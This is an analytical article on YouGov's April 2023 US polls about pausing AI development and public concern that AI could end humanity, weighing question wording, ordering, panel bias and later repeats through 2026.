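# YouGov's April 2023 poll on pausing AI and the fear of human extinction

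## What YouGov asked in April 2023 and what people answered

On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 20,810 adults in the United States about artificial intelligence (AI) and published the results the same day. It found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 46% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). From 7 to 11 April, YouGov put similar questions to 1,000 adult citizens in a second poll meant to test the first. In figures from both polls, "concerned" includes both "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers.

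The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) prompted the first poll. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, asked all AI labs to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Bengio and others signed it on 29 March, five days before YouGov asked the public about it, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from his research institute, Mila.

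### How YouGov ran the survey

The first poll followed the format of YouGov's Daily Questions. On most weekdays, according to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company asks a large sample three topical questions and publishes national results by the next weekday. Visitors to the website can answer too, but YouGov leaves their answers out of the final figures. If the procedure was the same in April 2023, the 20,810 respondents were all people taking a regular YouGov survey. YouGov says the format aims to get "the public's first judgement" on the issues of the day.

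Those respondents came from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join. YouGov recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and pays them in points they can exchange for small sums of money. New members state their age, gender, race, education and similar details, which YouGov uses to invite a group that resembles the population for each survey. It also excludes people who answer too fast or contradict themselves. People without internet access cannot take part, though YouGov estimates they are fewer than 5% of Americans.

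For a random sample, the pollster draws people from the whole population, and nobody's chance of selection depends on having volunteered. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, and the pollster has to correct for that afterwards as well as it can.

The main correction is weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Digital News Report's *YouGov Research Methods* gives a simple example in which men make up 48% of an electorate and women 52%, but the raw sample is half and half. Each man's answer therefore counts 0.96 times and each woman's 1.04 times. If 40% of the men and 50% of the women say yes to a question, the raw result is 45% and the weighted result is 45.2%. The correction is larger when a group is badly under-represented or holds very different views. For the Daily Questions, YouGov weights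 by age, gender, race, education and political party. The company concedes that weighting cannot fix an imbalance in a trait that isn't on the list. Interest in technology is one such trait.

YouGov disclosed little about how it applied any of this on 3 April. The results pages for that first poll give the question wording, the date, the sample size and the share of people who gave each answer, but no sampling method, margin of error or explanation of the weights. For the second poll, YouGov said it used sample matching. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *YG Matching and weighting basic description 2024* (2026) explains that the pollster first draws a true random sample of the target population, then looks in its panel for members who closely resemble each person drawn.

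YouGov publishes more detail about its longer surveys. For *Views on AI* (2023), a June poll of 2,000 citizens, it reported a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points and weights from 0.081 to 5.744, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 70 times as much as the least.

The first poll's margin of error was roughly 0.7 points either way, if its 20,810 respondents are treated as a simple random sample. If its weights were as uneven as those in the June poll, the margin would be about 0.8 points. Sampling error could therefore have changed the headline figures only slightly. A larger sample does not, however, reduce errors caused by question wording or recruitment.

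### The three questions

YouGov first asked how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". It lists six shares for the answers, 27%, 30%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 15%. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that AI Impacts updated until January 2024, reports that 57% thought it likely, 23% thought it unlikely, and 6% said that AI already was more intelligent. The remaining 15% were presumably not sure.

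YouGov next told respondents that over a thousand technology leaders had called for a worldwide halt to work on certain large AI systems because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked respondents whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

Finally, YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race". It did not specify a time frame or ask how likely people thought this was.

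| Six-month pause | Share | End of the human race | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 41% | Very concerned | 19% |
| Somewhat support | 28% | Somewhat concerned | 27% |
| Somewhat oppose | 9% | Not very concerned | 23% |
| Strongly oppose | 4% | Not at all concerned | 17% |
| Not sure | 18% | Not sure | 13% |

Supporters of the pause outnumbered opponents 69% to 13%, and most of them chose the stronger answer. Opinion on extinction was much more evenly divided, with 46% concerned and 40% not. Most of those concerned chose the milder answer, and only about one in five of all respondents was very concerned.

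If 69% supported a pause and 46% were concerned about extinction, then at least 23% of the sample supported a pause without saying they were concerned about extinction. YouGov did not ask people for their reasons. The Future of Life Institute's letter, which prompted the poll, gave several that were unrelated to extinction, including a flood of propaganda and the automation of jobs. YouGov's final question went further than the letter, which does not explicitly mention human extinction. The letter comes closest in its questions about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about losing control of civilisation.

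### The pause in the question and the pause in the letter

YouGov described a looser pause than the one the Future of Life Institute wanted. The letter applies only to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In its answers to critics, the institute stressed that this affected very few developers and left products already on the market and most AI research alone. When asked how to tell which systems were more powerful than GPT-4, it suggested a limit on the amount of computation used in a training run.

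YouGov told its respondents none of that. It referred to certain large-scale systems in the preamble and to "some kinds of AI development" in the question itself. A respondent could take those words to cover chatbots, driverless cars or face recognition, and could support a pause on one of these while having no opinion about the successors of GPT-4.

YouGov also did not specify who would do the pausing. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute called on labs to stop voluntarily, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Respondents had no way to say that they supported a voluntary halt but opposed a government order, or that they thought a voluntary halt worthless. YouGov also left out the purpose of the pause. The institute wanted labs and independent experts to spend the time writing shared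 safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. It called for a pause of at least six months, while YouGov asked about a pause of six months.

The missing details could have moved the answers in either direction. A narrower target might have won over some of the doubtful, and the mention of a government moratorium might have put others off. The 69% measures approval of the general idea that some AI work should stop for six months. It is not the share of Americans who endorsed the letter, since YouGov had not shown respondents most of its terms.

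### Differences between groups

Each results page for the first poll had a menu for viewing the answers of separate groups. YouGov's write-up commented on only one difference between groups, a "strong age effect" in which older Americans were less concerned about extinction. The evidence for the other groups is weaker, consisting of a summary that one reader posted online after looking over the charts by eye, without statistical tests.

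This reader saw no meaningful difference in concern about extinction by political party, region or gender. Younger people seemed more concerned than older people, as YouGov also remarked, and Black respondents seemed somewhat more concerned than white respondents, Hispanic respondents or those of other races. The reader saw no clear effect of age or race on support for the pause, particularly after combining strong and mild support.

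Such an impression is more reliable here than in an ordinary poll because the groups were so large. A group making up a tenth of the sample would contain about 2,000 people, enough for a margin of error of a little over two points before weighting. A wide gap between Democrats and Republicans would very likely have been visible on the charts, though a gap of three or four points could have escaped notice.

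A second poll partly supports YouGov's findings. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults later in April with questions modelled partly on YouGov's. Like YouGov, it found that support for a pause did not vary by political identity, and supporters outnumbered opponents in every group it examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. The oldest respondents appeared the most supportive, whereas YouGov found little difference by age. Belief that AI was at all likely to cause extinction declined with age, as it did in YouGov's poll.

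YouGov itself reported group figures for the second poll. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Each group probably had only around 200 people, since the June survey, which was twice the size, had a little over 400 in each. That gives each percentage a margin of error of seven or eight points, but the 30-point gap is far too wide for chance to explain.

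Most of that gap may have little to do with AI, because young adults seem to have worried more than older ones about human extinction from almost any cause. Early in the second poll, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and young adults were more than twice as likely as older ones to be concerned, by 62% to 29%. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to die out within ten years, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The age groups differed about as much on climate change, asteroids and alien invasion as on AI, but they did not differ on nuclear weapons or world war.

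People who used AI tools more often were more concerned about AI causing human extinction. Among those who used them somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything, although people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats. Age may again explain part of the difference, if younger adults were the heavier users, but YouGov's article did not separate the effects of age and AI use. Frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support the pause, and also more likely to oppose it, because far fewer of them were unsure.

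## How the poll was reported and the rival readings of it

The first poll spread mainly through online forums, a podcast and organisations that already worked on risks from AI. Few news outlets seem to have covered it. Those who discussed it disagreed almost immediately about whether YouGov had measured opinions Americans already held or had prompted those opinions.

### Coverage

On 5 April 2023, two days after the survey, the reader who had compared the groups by eye posted a summary of the results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites where many members worry about advanced AI. The reader gave both headline figures but cautioned that YouGov had mentioned technology leaders' fears before asking about the pause, which might have influenced the answers. The reader had also looked for an account of how YouGov ran this survey, found none, and relied on people who vouched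 for the company.

FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for analysing polls, discussed the survey in its politics podcast on 10 April. In the written introduction to the episode, *The Politics Of AI*, Druke (2023) quoted the extinction question word for word and asked whether it was "a good or bad use of polling". Druke gave no percentages there and did not answer the question. The hosts discussed how well the poll reflected public opinion and why politicians had been slow to regulate AI. A forum member who linked to the segment found the analysis disappointingly shallow.

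By then YouGov was already interviewing people for its second poll. It had changed the questions partly in response to comments from social media users and the media. Since the interviews began on 7 April, any press criticism that shaped the questions must have come before the podcast. In its own article on the results, YouGov led with the finding that nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. It printed the wording of the first poll's questions on extinction and the pause, and said in the opening paragraph that at least four other threats worried more people.

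Later writers used the figures less carefully. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a May 2023 blog post from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cited the 46% from the second poll with the caveat "if we take the results at face value". It described this group as "concerned" or "very concerned", but YouGov's milder answer was "somewhat concerned". Since 28 of the 46 points came from that answer, the change made most of the group sound more worried than they had said they were.

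The libertarian magazine Reason used the other headline figure. Its article *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*, published after mid-June 2023, reported that almost 70% of respondents endorsed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", a phrase from the end of YouGov's question. The article left out the preamble about technology leaders and their fears, gave no caveat and did not mention the extinction result. Reason had no obvious motive to exaggerate support for a pause, because it went on to argue that people have always feared new technology and that AI offers "far more to cheer than to fear". The unqualified figure suited that argument as evidence of how widespread what Reason saw as a mistake was.

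A May survey by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos received wider press coverage than YouGov's, even though they questioned only 4,415 people, about a fifth as many. They found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. Reuters is a news agency, so other outlets could run its story, as Inquirer did in *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other minds, repeated the extinction question in a 2023 survey and found 51.5% concerned. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), its paper on the survey, describes this as "moderately higher" than the 46% in YouGov's first poll. According to the paper, the researchers could not test whether the difference was statistically significant because YouGov had published too little about its results, the same problem the reader on the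 forums had run into.

### The case for taking the figures at face value

The most straightforward reading of the poll is that Americans were worried about AI and wanted developers to slow down. Supporters of a pause far outnumbered opponents, and about ten times as many people were strongly in favour as strongly against. Forum members who knew the polling industry described YouGov as highly reputable, and the poll's sample was about twenty times as large as that of YouGov's follow-up.

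The Sentience Institute's figure for concern about extinction was slightly higher than YouGov's, and YouGov noted that Conjointly, another survey company, had asked the same question and got similar results. If nearly half the respondents in each poll say they are concerned, critics need to explain why so many people would give an answer they do not mean.

The absence of a party divide strengthens this case. Voters in both parties would have had to reach the same view without instructions from their leaders, and a politician from either party could propose a pause without offending their own side. Later research also suggests that opinion on AI doesn't split by party. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, described AI as a rare topic that mostly unites Americans regardless of politics, race, age or gender. YouGov's results fit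 that description on party but not on age, because they showed a large age gap on extinction.

Neither a large sample nor a good reputation helps, however, if the pollster asks people about something they have never considered, because twenty thousand people can answer without much thought as easily as one thousand can.

### The case that most people had no opinion to report

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone makes up on the spot because a pollster asked. Soon after the summary appeared on the forums, one member argued that YouGov had collected answers of this kind, because most people knew nothing about the idea that AI might end the human race. Such answers are easily swayed and, unlike real beliefs, don't affect how people act, how they vote, or which experts and leaders they trust.

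YouGov's second poll contains some of the best evidence for this argument. Early in that survey, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned that it will end, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. YouGov concluded that naming a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. Some respondents may have sincerely become more worried as they went through the list, but then they were forming their views during the survey.

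Rethink Priorities ran its own poll later that month and asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. Rethink Priorities warned against taking a high figure for concern as a sign of "broad, active emotional engagement", and said that more work was needed to make sure such questions did not elicit "pseudo-opinions". But it had no comparable figures for other issues. Many people who sincerely think nuclear war could happen may not spend their days worrying about it either.

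An earlier survey suggests that many people ranked the more dramatic dangers of AI low. Reason noted that when the software company Tidio asked in 2022 which worries about AI were least important, 52% of respondents chose AI taking over the world, while 5% chose AI taking their jobs. GPT-4 did not yet exist, so some of those people may have changed their minds by the time of YouGov's poll the following April, but any such change was at most a few months old.

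Another forum member compared the poll with surveys on climate change. In one reported by the BBC, over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet support for European green parties had not surged. A third member replied that people alarmed about the climate may have good reasons not to vote green, since those parties tend to oppose nuclear power, which could reduce emissions. Young people are also only part of the electorate, so even a large shift among them would look small in national results. The comparison still has some force, because politicians had argued about climate change for decades. If a belief that grave moved few votes, a newer and vaguer fear about AI would probably move fewer.

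More recent evidence shows a similar gap between belief and priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title goes too far, because a voter can care about an issue that ranks third. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys, makes the more cautious general point that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

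Even the agreement between Republicans and Democrats may reflect weak opinions. Voters often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from politicians they trust, and in April 2023 neither party had given its voters much guidance on pausing AI. One forum member joked that Republicans and Democrats looked the same until somebody told them which side their team supported.

The argument fails if it means that people answered at random. Respondents who had no view could choose "not sure", and only 13% chose it when YouGov asked about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' poll, people were also more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. But general unease about new technology could produce the same pattern in people who had never thought about extinction. Their attitude would be real, but much vaguer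 than YouGov's question implied.

The share of people concerned was 46% in both polls, but this does not show that people's answers were firm, because many individuals could have changed their answers in ways that cancelled out. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question again some weeks later.

### The case for the poll as a forecast

In a further reply, one forum member accepted most of the non-attitude argument but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They argued that most people have no real beliefs on most topics, so YouGov had not missed some truer opinion. They thought the poll was still useful because it indicated that the public would be very concerned if AI became a prominent issue, and because it might make policymakers more interested in regulation. The member who had made the original objection partly agreed, calling the poll a good but weak sign.

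People who hold this view can point to issues on which opinion hardened after an event. In the 2026 discussion of the voter poll, Jain recalled the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that had protected abortion rights nationwide. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular but gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, also in that discussion, feared that AI would need a crisis to matter as much to voters. Polls can therefore understate a later reaction, but the comparison is less helpful for predicting which way a reaction to AI would go, because Americans had been forming opinions on abortion for half a century.

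Based on its own results, Rethink Priorities expected the public to be broadly receptive to well-designed regulation and to efforts to prevent an arms race between AI companies. It thought more extreme positions would have little mass appeal, partly because more people expected AI to do good than harm. It also thought its estimates might inform policymakers and campaigners.

Campaigners had already found a use for such figures. 80,000 Hours suggested that the 46% might mean it could worry less about sounding like science fiction when it discussed the dangers of AI. Even a hasty answer shows that the respondent did not think the idea too absurd to worry about, and campaigners who want a hearing need little more than that. A legislator deciding whether to spend effort on a bill needs to know much more, including whether voters would still support it after hearing its opponents' case.

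The forecast is weakest on the direction and timing of the change. If people form their opinions only when an issue becomes prominent, parties, companies and campaigners will try to shape those opinions, and some will argue against a pause. Forum members disagreed about the timing. One thought concern might last about a year, so that by the time AI became dangerous people would dismiss it as a stale problem from 2023. Another expected concern to grow as companies released more powerful systems. The first replied that public worry about Covid had fallen faster than the danger had.

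All these arguments involve two disagreements. The first is whether YouGov's wording, question order or panel produced the 46% and the 69%. The second is whether Americans' concern was durable and strong enough to affect how they vote or what their politicians do.

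## Whether the wording, the question order or the sample produced the result

Critics of the first poll pointed to four possible faults in its method. In the pause question, YouGov cited more than a thousand supporters of a pause and their fears, but no critics. It asked about extinction straight afterwards, while those fears were still fresh in respondents' minds. Respondents who said they were "concerned" could have meant that extinction was likely, or only that it would be terrible. Members of YouGov's opt-in panel may also have worried about AI more than other Americans. YouGov designed its second poll to check the effects of wording and order. Other pollsters put similar questions to different samples that month.

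### The second poll

YouGov rearranged the questionnaire to avoid making people assume that AI could end humanity, or turning them against AI before they answered. Respondents first said how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were that it would end from any cause. They then considered nine possible causes, including AI. YouGov had compiled the list from several sources, among them an earlier poll in which people suggested causes in their own words.

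For AI, YouGov first asked how likely it was to end the human race, then how concerned people were. Anyone who answered "impossible" skipped the question about concern. The pause question now came after the extinction questions, and YouGov dropped the question about AI becoming more intelligent than people.

The respondents were 1,000 adult citizens from the same opt-in panel. YouGov weighted their answers by voter registration, whether and how they had voted in 2020, party, and the usual demographic traits. The margin of error was about three points.

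After all these changes, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned, almost exactly as before, while 10% thought that outcome impossible. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats by the share of people concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). It was just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid impact (37%), and well ahead of a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

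### Question order and the fear of extinction

The share of people who were concerned stayed at 46% when YouGov moved the passage about "profound risks" later in the second poll, so reading it first probably hadn't raised concern much in the first poll. A small drop could have gone undetected, but a drop of five points or more would probably have shown.

However, YouGov changed several things at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of question order. The questionnaire no longer mentioned fears about AI beforehand, but it opened with questions about when humanity might end, which could also have raised concern. To measure the effect of order alone, YouGov would have had to ask a random half of its respondents about extinction before the pause and the other half after it. Still, if question order explains most of the 46%, two quite different questionnaires must have inflated the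 figure by the same amount.

The new questions did identify more doubters. AI Impacts reports that 47% were not concerned in the second poll, compared with 40% in the first. The 47% presumably includes the people who chose "impossible", which the first poll did not offer. The share of people concerned did not fall, so the increase was matched by a drop in "not sure" answers.

Naming a cause seems to have had a clearer effect. 66% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, but only 43% were concerned about it ending when the question named no cause. YouGov called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking that rain and thunder tomorrow are more likely than rain.

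The label fits answers about probability better than answers about concern. Concern is partly a feeling, and people can reasonably feel differently about the same outcome depending on its cause. A respondent might feel nothing about the end of the human race in general because they picture the sun burning out in billions of years, but worry about nuclear weapons because they picture a war next year that governments could prevent. Some of the answers that look inconsistent may come from people who read the general question that way.

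YouGov's figures on likelihood don't prove that respondents committed the fallacy either. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but the question about nuclear weapons apparently had no time limit.

One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine threats, including alien invasion. They make up about a fifth of those concerned about AI. Some of them may really worry about all nine, but others probably just gave similar answers all the way down the list.

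Other wordings produced much higher figures. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), a survey of 2,203 adults on 3 to 6 April, 63% were concerned about AI posing "an existential threat to humans", 17 points more than YouGov found on 3 April. In the Morning Consult poll, 35% were very concerned, nearly twice YouGov's 19%. People may have taken "existential threat" to mean a grave danger short of extinction. Morning Consult had also told them earlier in the survey that some companies claimed to see signs of human-level general intelligence in their AI, and had just asked about AI becoming sentient and acting on its own.

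YouGov's large age gap disappeared under this wording. Among adults under 35, 63% were concerned, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. The overall level of concern and who expresses it seem to depend on the exact question.

### What people meant by "concerned"

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, their report on Rethink Priorities' April poll, Elsey and Moss (2023) explained why they had not repeated YouGov's question about concern. They thought respondents could have been rating how likely extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt about it. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum had the same worry and predicted that the ambiguity had slightly raised the reported level of concern.

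In the second poll, the share of people concerned about a threat did not always match the share who thought it likely. According to YouGov, 62% considered an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI the figures were close, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. This suggests that few people said they were concerned merely because extinction would be bad. But the question about concern followed the one about likelihood, so someone who had just called extinction somewhat likely may have answered "somewhat concerned" to be consistent.

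YouGov also set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of extinction centuries away. Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods in their survey of 14 April, and estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI-caused extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely".

These results are compatible with YouGov's. The Rethink Priorities poll offered "only slightly likely" as an answer below "moderately likely", and some people with that view may have answered "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll. Many of the people YouGov counted as concerned probably thought extinction by AI was possible but remote. That would also help explain why so few people in the Rethink Priorities poll worried much about AI in their daily lives.

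Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, and AI came last: 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Each person could choose only one, so the poll did not measure how many would have ranked AI second. YouGov let people rate every threat, which is one reason concern about AI could seem much more widespread in its poll.

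To check whether people were hiding or exaggerating their beliefs, Elsey and Moss also asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. A person who is embarrassed to admit a belief may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both higher than the 9% who said they believed it themselves. If anything, this suggests that people slightly understated their own fears, though they may instead have overestimated everyone else's.

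Numerical estimates of the risk varied even more. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compared a survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 1% with another in which it was 15%. Respondents to the first survey chose from six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest. AI Impacts concluded that people's true estimates, if they have any, must be much lower than 15% because they consider several other threats bigger, but this does not quite follow, since some people may think several kinds of catastrophe very likely. Still, a fifteenfold difference between two surveys is a good reason not to take either number literally and not to convert YouGov's 46% into a probability.

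### How the wording affected support for a pause

For the pause question, YouGov ran a split-sample experiment, randomly assigning respondents to one of three wordings. One group saw only the question of whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A second group also saw the original preamble about technology leaders and their fears. A third group saw that preamble followed by the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

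Support was 57% with no preamble, 61% with the original wording and 60% with the critics added. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20% respectively. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

The groups were too small to establish that. If YouGov divided its 1,000 respondents equally, each wording went to about 333 people. The margin of error for the gap between two groups combines the uncertainty in both. For 57% and 61%, it is

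1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) ≈ 0.075,

or about seven and a half points, and slightly more after weighting. The observed gap was four points. The original preamble could therefore have raised support by as much as 11 or 12 points, or lowered it by three or four. The test rules out the possibility that the preamble created most of the support for a pause, but it cannot rule out a modest push.

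YouGov would have needed about 1,160 people per wording for a four-point gap to exceed the margin of error. Its first poll had 20,810 respondents. If it had divided them among the three wordings, it could have detected a gap of less than two points.

When the second poll repeated the first poll's wording, support fell from 69% to 61% and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The margin of error for comparing the first poll's large sample with the second poll's group of 333 is five or six points, so chance alone would not usually produce an eight-point fall.

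The timing and question order also differed between the polls. The second poll took place four to eight days after the first, when the letter was no longer fresh news, and YouGov noted that the first was taken close to the letter's release. Support would have had to fall quickly for timing to explain the difference, which is possible if opinions were weak. In the second poll, the pause question also followed a list of nine threats. Comparing AI with nuclear war may have made AI seem less urgent, but thinking about extinction could just as easily have increased support for a pause.

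The restriction to citizens cannot explain much of the fall. Non-citizens make up less than a tenth of US adults. Even if they were a full tenth and all supported a pause, 61% support among citizens would mean only 65% among all adults. The rest of the difference could come from the samples, since YouGov used a longer questionnaire in the second poll and may have selected and weighted respondents differently.

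Other pollsters' results suggest that the 69% was unusually high. On the same days as the first poll and just after it, Morning Consult found 56% in favour of a pause on the development of advanced AI and 21% against. Several questions earlier, its respondents had read that Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a pause, so a lack of prompting does not explain the lower figure. The lower figure is also evidence against a brief surge in support while the letter was in the news.

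Elsey and Moss found 51% in favour and 25% against. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, and that others disagreed. They attributed the lower support than in YouGov's polls to this more neutral wording. But 20% of their respondents were neutral, and YouGov had offered "not sure" but no neutral option. A middle option tends to attract people who would otherwise lean one way. Counting only those who took a side removes most of that effect, and support was still somewhat lower than in YouGov's polls.

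Support dropped much further when the proposal was harsher. In Ipsos' *Tech and Society Survey* (2023), a poll of 1,008 adults from 20 to 24 April, 44% supported and 41% opposed the government "temporarily banning the use of AI systems" until people understood them better. Unlike the pause in the letter, this ban would have shut down products people already used.

| Poll | Proposal and wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
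|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Six-month pause, supporters cited | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll | Six-month pause, nobody cited | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll | Six-month pause, supporters cited | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll | Six-month pause, supporters and critics cited | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Morning Consult | Pause on developing advanced AI | 56% | 21% | 73% |
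| Elsey and Moss | Pause, both sides cited | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Ipsos | Temporary government ban on use | 44% | 41% | 52% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every poll about a pause, so that finding does not depend on YouGov's one-sided preamble. The level of support varies with the question, and 50% to 60% is a better estimate for April 2023 than 69%.

Jackson, Feldman and Mendez (2023), in *How Do Americans Feel About Generative AI?*, interpreted the Ipsos results to mean that Americans wanted some regulation but no bans. It is more accurate to say that the public was divided on a ban, even though a ban is far more drastic than the measure in the letter. The ban lacked majority support, but slightly more people favoured it than opposed it, and the three-point gap was within the margin of error.

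The harsher proposal also divided the parties, unlike the pause questions from YouGov and Rethink Priorities. Republicans supported the ban by 53% to 33%, and Democrats by 43% to 41%. The ten-point gap in support is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

### Who joins an online panel

A forum member who distrusted YouGov's panel cited research by Sturgis and Kuha (2022) on problem gambling in Britain. YouGov's estimate was far higher than estimates from random samples, presumably because people at risk of problem gambling prefer to gamble online and an online panel therefore contains too many of them. The member suspected that people comfortable with the internet worry more about AI because they understand it better, but conceded that people who fear computers might avoid them.

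Some evidence suggests that online samples included too many AI users. In Morning Consult's poll, 33% of respondents had used an AI application in the previous month. Ipsos found that 20% had used an AI chatbot and 9% an image generator, so no more than 29% had used either. Ipsos recruits its panel by drawing households at random from a postal database of every address in the country, and gives a tablet and internet connection to members without access (*Americans hold mixed opinions on AI*, 2023). But the two pollsters asked about AI use differently, so wording may explain part of the gap.

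Even a large surplus of AI users in the sample would not have changed YouGov's result much. In its second poll, concern about extinction was 26 points higher among frequent users than among people who never used AI. A panel with ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few non-users would have overstated total concern by only 2.6 points.

Leaving out people who are not online could not have changed the result much either. Elsey and Moss cite a 2021 estimate that about 7% of US adults never use the internet. If YouGov missed all of them and none were concerned about AI, its 46% should have been about 43%. If all of them were concerned, it should have been about 50%.

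Elsey and Moss also looked for this bias in their own opt-in sample. They had advertised their questionnaire only as a survey about current attitudes, so people could not join because AI interested them. Weighting the results by how often people used the internet barely changed their estimates. Where frequent and infrequent users differed, infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, the opposite of what the forum member had suspected. But even the infrequent users took paid surveys online, so they may not resemble other people who rarely go online.

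An opt-in panel could still differ from the public in an unmeasured trait, as with the gamblers. Asking a random sample YouGov's extinction question would have been the best check. Ipsos polled such a sample that April but asked about the effect of AI "on jobs and society", and 71% said they were concerned.

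## Whether the concern lasted, mattered to voters and stayed nonpartisan

The share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by late 2024, then rose to 45% by April 2026.

### Repeats of the extinction question

| Date of YouGov poll | Respondents | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
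| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | – | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The late-2024 figure comes from *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary of the poll on the marketing website MarketingProfs. Both 2025 figures come from YouGov's article on its June survey.

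Most of these samples were small. YouGov (2026) gave a margin of error of 3.8 points for its April 2026 survey, which means a margin of about 5.4 points for the difference between two polls of that size. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to April 2026 is well above that margin. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just above it, assuming those samples were also around 1,100. The one-point difference between the first poll and April 2026 could easily be chance, though the true change might also have been a fall of five points or a rise of three.

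Some of the polls covered all adults and others only citizens, but non-citizens are too few for this to matter much. Differences between the questionnaires are harder to adjust for. In April 2026, the extinction question was the last of the 30 that YouGov published. Before reaching it, respondents had rated their concern about ten other effects of AI, such as deepfakes and job losses, and had answered questions about conscious machines and deadly force. These questions could have made them more worried. If they did, concern in 2026 was really somewhat lower than in April 2023, when the first poll asked only two questions beforehand. The comparison with late 2024 is probably more reliable, since that survey also covered people's feelings about AI, its effects on society and the risk to their own jobs.

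The share of people who were very concerned hardly changed. It was 19% in the first poll, 18% in November 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026.

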